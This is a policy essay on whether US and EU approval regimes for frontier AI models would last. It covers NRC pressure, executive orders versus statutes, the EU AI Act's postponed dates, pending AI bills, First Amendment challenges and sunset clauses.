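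Approving AI models looks more like setting bank capital requirements than setting interest rates. In both AI approval and bank capital regulation, the regulator imposes a visible cost on a few powerful firms to prevent a rare disaster, and has no monthly figure to justify it. Bank regulation is also less legally secure than monetary policy. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review, and the order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its bank regulation. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that it remains unsettled how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors are protected from removal without cause.

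### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest American equivalent to an AI licensing body, because nobody may operate a commercial reactor without its consent. At the start of 2025, it had many of the safeguards people propose for AI. Its five commissioners served staggered five-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and they had the same protection from removal as FTC commissioners. Fees from the companies it regulates covered nearly all of its budget.

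On May 23, 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations in the same time. Three weeks later he dismissed one of its Democratic members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. According to press reports that summer, an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told the commission's leaders they would be expected to "rubber stamp" reactors already tested by the Energy or Defense Department.

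Congress also wanted some of this change. Many people in both parties considered the commission too slow, and in 2024 Congress had already passed a law, with large majorities, directing it to license reactors more efficiently. Faster decisions can be just as careful. It is too early to tell whether the commission has become less willing to refuse an unsafe design, and because serious reactor accidents are rare, it may take decades to find out.

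The commission charges applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs. Trump's order put pressure on it by directing it to enforce the new deadlines with caps on the hourly fees it could recover, so that a slow review would cost it money. An AI regulator that billed developers for testing would be open to the same tactic unless the statute set its fees.

The licence requirement survived because it comes from an act of Congress, which Trump had no power to repeal. But he changed who made the decisions and how quickly they had to make them, both a year before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*.

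## Does a statute hold better than an executive order?

The usual argument for putting pre-deployment approval in a statute is that a president can't repeal it alone. The licence requirement for nuclear reactors outlasted an unfriendly president because only Congress could abolish it, whereas Biden's reporting rules for AI rested on Executive Order 14110 and ended when the next president revoked it. Research on how long orders and laws last broadly supports this argument, but governments have several ways to make a law ineffective without repealing it.

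### How long executive orders last

An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have. Thrower points out in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that a later president can cancel or amend it just by issuing another. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he took office in 2017.

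Most orders survive all the same. The political scientist Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard, which here means the chance that a president will revoke an order in a given period if it is still in force. The unsigned study notes in Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke* give these results:

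- Presidents revoked about a quarter of the orders.
- The hazard was about 20 percent lower for orders issued when the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress.
- It was about 30 percent lower for orders that relied on a recent statute.
- It was higher when a president of the other party was in office.

Thrower's explanation for the second result is that conflict between the branches produces better orders with wider agreement behind them.

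A 30 percent lower hazard could affect what developers do. Suppose, for illustration, that an order has a 70 percent chance of being revoked before a developer finishes its model. The lower hazard would reduce that chance to about 57 percent. In the earlier example, the developer prepared for the safety tests only if the chance of reversal was below 62.5 percent, so a recent statute behind the order would have been enough to make it prepare.

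But the average order is a poor guide to how long an order on AI approval would last. Many orders deal with routine matters that no successor cares about, and some remain on the books only because nobody has cancelled them. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked at once more than 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. An approval order would also need constant enforcement, so it would stop keeping models off the market as soon as someone revoked it. By contrast, a successor can't reverse an order that has already made secret files public.

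A court might strike down an approval order even while the president still supports it. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, concludes that agencies would need a new act of Congress to run an approval regime. Trump issued 292 executive orders between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order*. Courts have invalidated several of the most prominent, including his new tariffs and his attempt to end birthright citizenship for some immigrants' children.

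### How long laws last

To repeal a federal law, the House and the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it. Senators can filibuster most repeals, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Opponents can therefore block repeal by controlling any one of these points. These obstacles also protect a badly designed law from repeal.

Congress can't make a statute harder to repeal by writing a stricter repeal rule into it. In 1810 the Supreme Court accepted that one legislature cannot limit a later one's power to pass ordinary laws. If an approval statute required a three-quarters vote for its own repeal, a later Congress could still repeal the whole statute, including that clause, in the usual way.

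Laws also end more often than people tend to assume. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced every domestic programme the federal government set up between 1971 and 2003, and found that Congress often ended or restructured programmes and made large changes to their budgets. A programme was most at risk when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted substantially since its creation.

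A change of party therefore threatens both orders and statutes, but the presidency changes hands in a day, while a hostile party usually needs several elections to gain full control of Congress. The two studies can't show how much longer a statute lasts, because one counts presidential directives and the other mostly spending programmes. Neither covers much that resembles a licence for a few powerful companies. Statutes may last partly because they needed more support to pass. If so, copying an unpopular order into a statute would protect it less than the survival of other statutes suggests. The protection should be greater if both parties vote for the law.

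### Emptying a law without repealing it

In July 2017 the Senate failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. Five months later, Republicans used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority to cut the penalty for not having insurance to zero, though the duty to buy it remained in the statute. Since fines on AI developers also bring in revenue, Congress might be able to cut them the same way.

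Congress can also weaken a statute by withholding money, so the Institute for Security and Technology's warning about understaffed evaluators applies to a statute as much as to an order. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* describes a House proposal to give the testing centre CAISI $300 million and the task of evaluating frontier models for three years. That sum is useful, but CAISI would need more money from Congress when it ran out.

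The effect of a budget cut depends on what happens when officials do nothing. An American law lets people with criminal convictions apply to the federal firearms bureau to regain the right to own a gun, but since 1992 Congress has barred the bureau from spending money on these applications. Applicants therefore remained banned, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not grant the applications instead. If an AI law kept each model off the market until officials approved it, cutting the regulator's budget would delay releases, and developers would have reason to lobby for more staff. If models could go on sale unless officials objected, the same cut would help any developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

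The executive can also decline to enforce a law. In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by January 19, 2025, or lose access to American app stores. Large majorities of both parties voted for the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he kept extending the order until a deal closed a year later. The statute allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and Trump had not met the conditions for it.

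Even so, the unenforced law had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for several weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. A developer might be equally wary of an official's promise to ignore an approval law, because a later administration could sue over past releases. An approval law can further reduce the risk of non-enforcement by letting someone outside the administration enforce it. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let state attorneys general sue for some of its penalties.

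### The European Union's postponed dates

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, is the best recent example of postponement. Its most demanding rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. Before selling such a system, a company must manage its risks, document how it works and show that it meets the law's requirements. Companies usually assess their own compliance, so even these rules rarely require government approval.

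Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies expected to comply by following technical standards that European standards bodies were writing, but these ran late. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. "There is no stop the clock," a spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, told reporters the next day, refusing the request.

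On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* explains that the first version of the proposal tied the start date to the readiness of the standards. Once the Commission decided that companies had adequate standards or guidance, the rules would apply within six months for uses such as hiring, and within a year for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Without that decision, they would still apply in late 2027 and August 2028, respectively. CADE objected that companies would face a shifting deadline.

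The final law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set fixed dates instead. The law firm Cooley lists the changes:

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
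| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The EU AI Office's enforcement powers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The EU adopted the Omnibus on June 29, 2026, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had ignored the original deadline because they expected a delay were right, and those that had trusted the Commission had spent money on compliance earlier than they needed to. Both now have reason to doubt the new deadline of December 2027.

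Some of the delay was a reasonable correction, because companies could not be sure how to comply without finished standards. The Commission gave this as its main reason. But the AI Act had not stated that late standards would move the dates, and the standards were already behind schedule when the Commission ruled out a pause. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports an analysis by two campaign groups, which found that 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. Business groups therefore had more access to officials, but the figures do not establish whose arguments changed the Commission's mind.

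The postponement may also have permanent effects. The AI Act generally exempts systems already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless the company significantly changes them afterward. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system sold before December 2, 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". According to Cooley, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design does not materially change. Companies therefore have an incentive to release their riskiest systems before the new date. An approval law for frontier models would create a similar rush if it exempted existing models, but the exemptions would matter for less time because frontier models go out of date within months.

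### Why the rules on general-purpose models kept their dates

The AI Act's duties on frontier models fared better. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, as planned.

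None of these EU rules requires approval before release. A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold, but may then release it without waiting for consent. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

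These duties were already in force when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following. They applied to few companies, and most of the leading developers had signed a code of practice that explained how to comply, so those developers could not argue that they lacked guidance. The duties were also fairly light, and a rule that could stop a release might have met much more resistance. One comparison can't show which of these conditions kept the duties from being postponed, but legislators could reproduce most of them by finishing the first version of the tests before an approval law passes and having the law apply soon afterward.

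### The 737 MAX deadline

A legislature can drop one of the standards behind an approval requirement and still keep the requirement. Congress tightened the rules on aircraft certification in December 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. One provision gave Boeing two years to certify the remaining versions of the 737 MAX. After that, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could not approve any new airliner without a modern system that alerts the crew to faults and shows which to deal with first.

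Congress presumably expected Boeing to finish in time, but two versions, the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, were still waiting for approval in 2022. Boeing had already built the aircraft, and airlines had ordered hundreds of them. Boeing said it might cancel the MAX 10 if it had to redesign the cockpit. It also argued that pilots would be safer if every 737 worked in the same way. Relatives of the crash victims and a prominent pilots' union opposed an extension.

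In late December 2022, as the deadline arrived, Congress attached a waiver to a spending bill that it had to pass to keep the government open. In return, Boeing had to add two safety improvements to the MAX 10, and airlines later had to fit them to the 737 MAXs already in service. One was a better way to measure the wings' angle to the oncoming air, which a faulty sensor had measured incorrectly in both crashes. The other let pilots switch off false warnings.

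This closely resembles the flood plain example. The rule was easiest to support when the affected aircraft were unfinished, and Congress abandoned it when enforcing it would have wasted them. Passing the rule as a statute did not prevent this, because a spending bill gave Boeing's supporters a convenient way to change the law. But in return, Congress secured improvements to aircraft that were already flying. Boeing also still had to meet the remaining requirements, and the FAA could refuse approval. Three years after the waiver, the FAA was still reviewing both versions and had certified neither.

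### The American bills

Congress had enacted none of the main proposals for frontier AI by early December 2026. Of these, only the MONITOR Act would create pre-deployment approval in the strict sense.

| Proposal | Who decides | Power over a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act (Senator Mark Warner) | The National Security Agency (NSA) receives the models; a new board deals with their risks | Developers must hand over a model at least 21 days before release | Introduced in the Senate in 2026 |
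| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Temporary emergency orders | Referred to House committees on July 23, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Emergency orders to shut down or limit a model | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
| Senate draft (John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar) | The federal government; no agreement yet on who runs the tests | Could block models judged unsafe | No published text in mid-September 2026 |
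| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Could block a dangerous model, but release is otherwise allowed | House discussion draft, December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new commission | No release without approval | Proposed in December 2026 |

Warner's bill would put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Developers would have to give the NSA their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's text (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) defines a frontier model by whether it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This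 definition should stay useful longer than a compute threshold, but developers and officials will disagree more often about which models it covers.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the earlier bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. As introduced in July, the bill covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a power for a new Commerce under secretary to raise this threshold, but none to lower it. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26, Congress might soon have to pass another law to cover the models it meant to regulate.

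The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations licensed by the under secretary. If one found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one, and could renew the longer order only after a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could challenge the order in a federal court in Washington.

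These rules would have addressed several of Anthropic's complaints about the export controls in June. They would also make a long suspension hard to sustain. The Secretary would have to make five separate decisions, starting with a preliminary order, to keep a dangerous model off the market for a year, and the developer could lobby against each one. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, a refusal would stand without renewal.

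The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would block some of the ways an administration might get around the law, but an official could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign army would get the model.

The AI Kill Switch Act is aimed at systems that escape human control. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their models or face fines of up to $2 million a day. Defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill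 switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. This leaves room to adapt, but a president who disliked the law could have the agency narrow its coverage.

The Senate draft had powerful support, since Thune leads the Republican majority, Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, and Klobuchar is a senior Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people close to the talks said it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) notes that negotiators had not settled how much power the government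 would have, and that Cruz had already cancelled one committee session before the August recess.

The Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override some state laws. If the federal government later stopped enforcing its own law, states could not easily regulate in its place. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, described the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a draft called GAAIA, as the best attempt so far at a federal framework. But LawAI recommended that Congress not pass GAAIA without narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. Congress could reduce the risk by overriding state laws only while the federal agency is actually carrying out its reviews.

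### Licensing and free speech

An approval law would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge. A developer whose model the government had refused might argue that the model was speech and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. If a judge suspended the law while the case continued, the developer could release its model without any action by Congress or the president.

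The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court ruled that the program's source code (the version that people write and read) was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but treated object code (the version that only machines read) differently. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the question remains open.

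Mark and Scher apply the same distinction to AI. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them. They think a model's weights are more like object code, because nobody uses billions of numbers to communicate an idea. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as human speech, but not to give the model rights of its own.

On the last point, developers can reasonably reply that the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, and that a ban on a language model keeps a great deal of text from its users. The model's function is to produce language, so separating the machine from the speech may be harder than it is for encryption. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit, but higher courts have not settled the question.

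Mark and Scher expect an approval law to survive even if the First Amendment applies, because courts accept some licensing schemes that have proper safeguards. They are more doubtful about classifying AI research as secret, which they compare to a direct ban on publication. Scher has some reason to be optimistic about the legal case, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for much tighter limits on AI. But the TikTok ruling supports their view. The Supreme Court assumed that forcing a sale affected speech and still upheld the law, because Congress was trying to protect Americans' data from a foreign adversary, not to suppress particular opinions. A test of whether a model can break into a power station could be defended on similar grounds. A test of political bias or offensive answers would be much harder to justify, and including one might endanger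 the whole regime.

Courts also look at a licensing scheme's procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film-licensing board to decide quickly and to prove its case in court if it wanted to stop a screening. Under later rulings, the requirements are looser for licences that don't depend on what a speaker wants to say, but officials still need clear standards and courts must be able to review their decisions. The FRONTIER Act's short deadlines, hearing and burden of proof would fit these rulings well.

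The MONITOR Act's default would be more exposed to a challenge, because a commission without enough members to vote could block a model indefinitely. Congress could set a deadline for the commission's decision and let the developer go to court if the commission missed it. The model would stay off the market during the case. The judge would order the commission to decide and, if it still failed to act, would rule on the safety evidence directly. The judge would need technical advisers to assess that evidence, and the court would have to finish the case within weeks.

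## Do expiry dates protect an approval regime or endanger it?

Congress could put a deadline on the approval law itself, as well as on the commission's decisions. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers often add one when they disagree about a proposal or doubt the evidence behind it, and both problems affect the approval of AI models. The approval law would have the same force as any other until the expiry date, but would then lapse if Congress did nothing.

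### More votes and a second look

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that a sunset clause makes a law easier to pass because opponents know they will get another chance to stop it. The idea dates back to the first Congress, where Elbridge Gerry wanted an end date on a proposed import tax because the president or a single chamber could otherwise block its repeal.

The evidence that sunset clauses win votes is mixed. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills introduced in Congress between 2007 and 2009. About 13 percent of the bills with time limits passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. Some of the temporary bills may have been less controversial, but Fagan and Bilgel estimated that a sunset clause made a bill about 60 percent more likely to pass. If the same were true of AI bills, proposing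 a temporary law would produce more years of required pre-deployment approval, on average, than proposing a permanent one, provided the temporary law lasted more than five-eighths as long.

Underhill and Ayres then ran an experiment with 1,639 American adults. Each read about a proposed health law, and the researchers varied whether it leaned left or right and whether it had an expiry date. Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Members of Congress may behave differently from the public, but a bill's sponsors shouldn't assume that an expiry date will win over their opponents.

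A sunset clause also gives lawmakers a chance to correct mistakes. Gersen thinks this is most valuable when the first decision is likely to be wrong, as it may be when the public overreacts to a frightening new risk. Lobbyists who know they must return to the same legislators in a few years also have more reason to be honest about costs. A sunset clause therefore partly answers Dean Ball's worry about locking in a bad system. Ranchordás (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, adds that some temporary uncertainty can make the law more predictable in the long run by letting it keep up with society.

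Legislators don't always use the opportunity. Gersen gives the example of a tax credit for hiring certain workers, which Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

### A date to aim for

The obstacles that make a permanent law hard to repeal also make a temporary law hard to renew. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 percent chance of favouring an approval regime, independently of one another. The chance that all three would agree is under 3 percent for repeal, but only about 34 percent for renewal. The real chance of renewal may be higher, because their views are linked and leaders can attach a renewal to a bill that must pass.

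A 34 percent chance of renewal would be too low for the developer in the earlier numerical example to prepare a model due after the expiry date. That developer prepares only if the chance of reversal is below 62.5 percent, so the chance of renewal must be above 37.5 percent.

The regime can therefore weaken well before it ends. Suppose a law lasts seven years and developers have to start their safety preparation two years before release. If they expect renewal to fail, they will stop preparing new models after the fifth year. A developer with an unprepared model near the end could also hold it back until the law lapsed. In the example, if the lapse were certain, the developer would gain by waiting as long as the delay reduced the release's value of 8 units by less than 3.

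Gersen points out that this behaviour also distorts the evidence. Companies may do little to adapt to a costly rule that they expect to expire. The rule then looks less useful than a permanent version would have been, and legislators may end it when they should have kept it. If developers doubted that Congress would renew an AI approval law, they could prepare less for it, and the poor results would give Congress a reason not to renew it.

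An expiry date can reduce opposition in a law's early years, since opponents have little reason to spend money repealing a law that will soon end anyway. Some of the law's effects may also outlast it. *After the sunset*, a paper on the residual effect of temporary legislation, finds that temporary laws also affect compliance that doesn't depend on enforcement. A developer might keep a testing team it built under an expired law, but it would probably be less willing to keep holding back profitable models.

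### Drug-review fees

In the United States, the FDA's power to collect fees from drug companies lasts five years at a time. Congress first granted it in 1992 and has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, on the day it was due to expire. The fees let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it has accepted target dates for its approval decisions.

Only the fees are temporary. If they lapsed, a company would still need the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, but it would wait longer because the agency would have fewer reviewers. The FDA and the industry would both lose, so both ask Congress to renew the fees.

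A drawback of renewal is that it reopens negotiations over review speed each time. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard drug review to 10 months and kept the 6-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics also feared that fees from the companies the FDA regulated made it too dependent on them.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the deadlines affected safety, using approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004, before and after the fees began. Once there were deadlines, approvals clustered just before them. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), the drugs approved just in time were more likely to have problems later, including safety withdrawals and label changes. A summary in *News Briefs* puts their rate of withdrawals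 and serious warnings at up to five times that of other drugs. The painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, was among the drugs approved just before a deadline.

Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this result. Difficult drugs may take longer to review and be more dangerous, but drugs that missed their deadline did better than those approved just before it. Carpenter and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric Times, recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines". An AI regulator would face the same pressure at every renewal, as the White House did before it shortened its planned review of AI models.

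The Environmental Protection Agency, which reviews new chemicals before companies can make them, went through similar bargaining in 2026. Its power to charge fees for these reviews was due to expire on September 30. In August the trade group SOCMA (2026) released a survey of chemical manufacturers and called reform of the reviews critical to American manufacturing. Congress extended that power through a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2 (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*).

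### Chemical plants

A programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists fared very differently. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security required high-risk plants to report their dangerous chemicals, follow a security plan and check workers against the government's terrorist watchlist. The legal authority for the whole programme was temporary.

In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The Senate can skip its slower procedures only if no member objects, and senators were about to leave for the summer. The program's authority expired on July 28.

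Paul objected that nobody had properly reviewed the programme's cost and effectiveness, according to Florida Politics' *Laurel Lee continues leadership on anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities* (2024). A sunset clause is supposed to prompt such a review, but this one ended the programme without it. Mark Green, who chaired the responsible House committee, had asked for a study of what ending the programme would do. He told Bloomberg Government, "I guess we’ll find out this way" (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

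The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer inspect plants or enforce their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. It had carried out about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found security gaps, according to HSToday. It had also checked about 300 new names a day against the watchlist.

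The programme has not returned. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in *Chemical Security* (2026) that plants were now responsible for their own security and could not check the watchlist themselves. CISA officials and industry representatives told the GAO that losing these checks was the plants' biggest difficulty since the programme ended, though Paul had predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025. The lapse probably doesn't explain all of that fall, since some employees also left through federal resignation programmes. The GAO recommended offering voluntary checks, but the department disagreed.

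Industry supported both the drug fees and the chemical programme, but a lapse would have affected companies differently. A drug company can't sell a new product until the FDA has reviewed it, whereas a chemical plant can keep operating without an inspection. If an AI approval law simply expired, developers could release their models without approval, so the effect would be more like that of the chemical programme lapsing.

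Even a law that directly benefits companies may last only through a series of short-term extensions. Banks, utilities and other businesses want Congress to extend until 2035 the legal protections for sharing information about cyberattacks. As of early November 2026, those protections were due to end on December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

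### End dates in three AI proposals

Three proposals in Congress put end dates on different things: a federal testing programme, a limit on state laws, and exemptions from federal rules.

| Proposal | What ends | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The federal testing programme | 7 years after enactment | The programme closes, but the ban on releasing models without joining it remains in the statute |
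| Great American AI Act draft | The block on state laws about AI development | After 3 years | States can regulate again |
| Cruz's SANDBOX Act | Each company's waiver from federal rules | After 2 years, with up to four renewals | The rules apply to the company again |

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would bar a developer from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer joined the Energy Department's testing programme and supplied the information officials requested. The model would not have to pass any test. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

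The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no end date. If the programme lapsed, the text would still require developers to take part in it. A court would probably conclude that this duty had ended too, because the alternative would be to ban every new model above the threshold, an extreme result for Congress to have chosen without mentioning it. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that says whether the duty ends with the programme.

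The bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including any licensing requirements, and to update it every year. Congress would have evidence long before the expiry date, but the bill would not require it to vote on the plan.

The Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the block could cover three state laws on frontier developers. The states would get their powers back after three years unless Congress extended the block. Companies that preferred a single set of national rules would have to ask for an extension, and supporters of stricter federal rules could demand something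 in return.

The draft would also have given the testing centre CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That money might have run out at about the same time as the block on state laws expired, so Congress could have negotiated over both together. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups despite the end date.

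Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would put the time limit on exemptions, letting an AI company ask for a two-year waiver from a federal rule while it tried out a product. Cruz's supporters note in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that more than fifty countries have used similar schemes, known as regulatory sandboxes, for new financial services.

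The waivers could last ten years in practice. The White House science office would have to renew one on request unless circumstances had changed materially or the company had broken the terms and could not fix the violation. Lawfare describes companies as operating outside the rules temporarily, and "perhaps permanently". The office could also overrule an agency that refused a waiver, and if an agency missed its 90-day deadline, the office would presume that it had no objection. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill, describes waivers in such cases as automatic, but the bill only lets the office proceed with the application.

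This bill could weaken a permanent approval law. It would allow waivers of agency rules, including those that set "licensing, or authorization requirements", but not of statutes. If Congress required approval by statute and left the regulator to write the tests, a developer could ask for a waiver from the tests. An approval law should therefore bar such waivers of its tests.

Regulators might still learn from waivers which rules are unnecessary. But Ranchordás (2021) warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that poor design often makes the results of such experiments unreliable. Under Cruz's bill, companies would choose whether to apply and would report on their own risks and benefits. If the companies that applied were unusually careful, their results would reveal little about how other companies would behave without the rule.

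A president can also add expiry dates to rules that Congress left open-ended. In 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14270 told energy regulators to put conditional end dates on existing regulations, which could be extended by up to five years at a time. One of those regulators, FERC, set a date of December 5, 2026 for various rules. In November it sent the White House another rule. *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) suggests that this rule may extend some of them. A later president might do the same to an AI regulator's tests, unless the statute kept each test in force until the regulator replaced it.

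### What should happen if Congress does nothing

Congress can also require a review without making the law expire, or arrange for a stricter rule to take effect if it fails to act.

| Default | Who needs a new law | Main danger | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law expires | Its supporters | One blocked vote can end it | Emergency powers, waivers and limits on state law |
| The law continues after a compulsory review | Its opponents | Congress may ignore the review and keep a bad rule | The basic requirement to get approval |
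| A stricter rule takes effect | Those who would find it too strict | Congress may deadlock, and the rule may do real damage | Forcing Congress to replace a temporary arrangement |

Expiry is best for powers that the government should have to keep justifying, such as the renewable suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act. If officials can't justify another 90 days, the developer should be able to release its model again. Expiry also suits benefits that companies want to keep, because those companies will do much of the work of getting them renewed.

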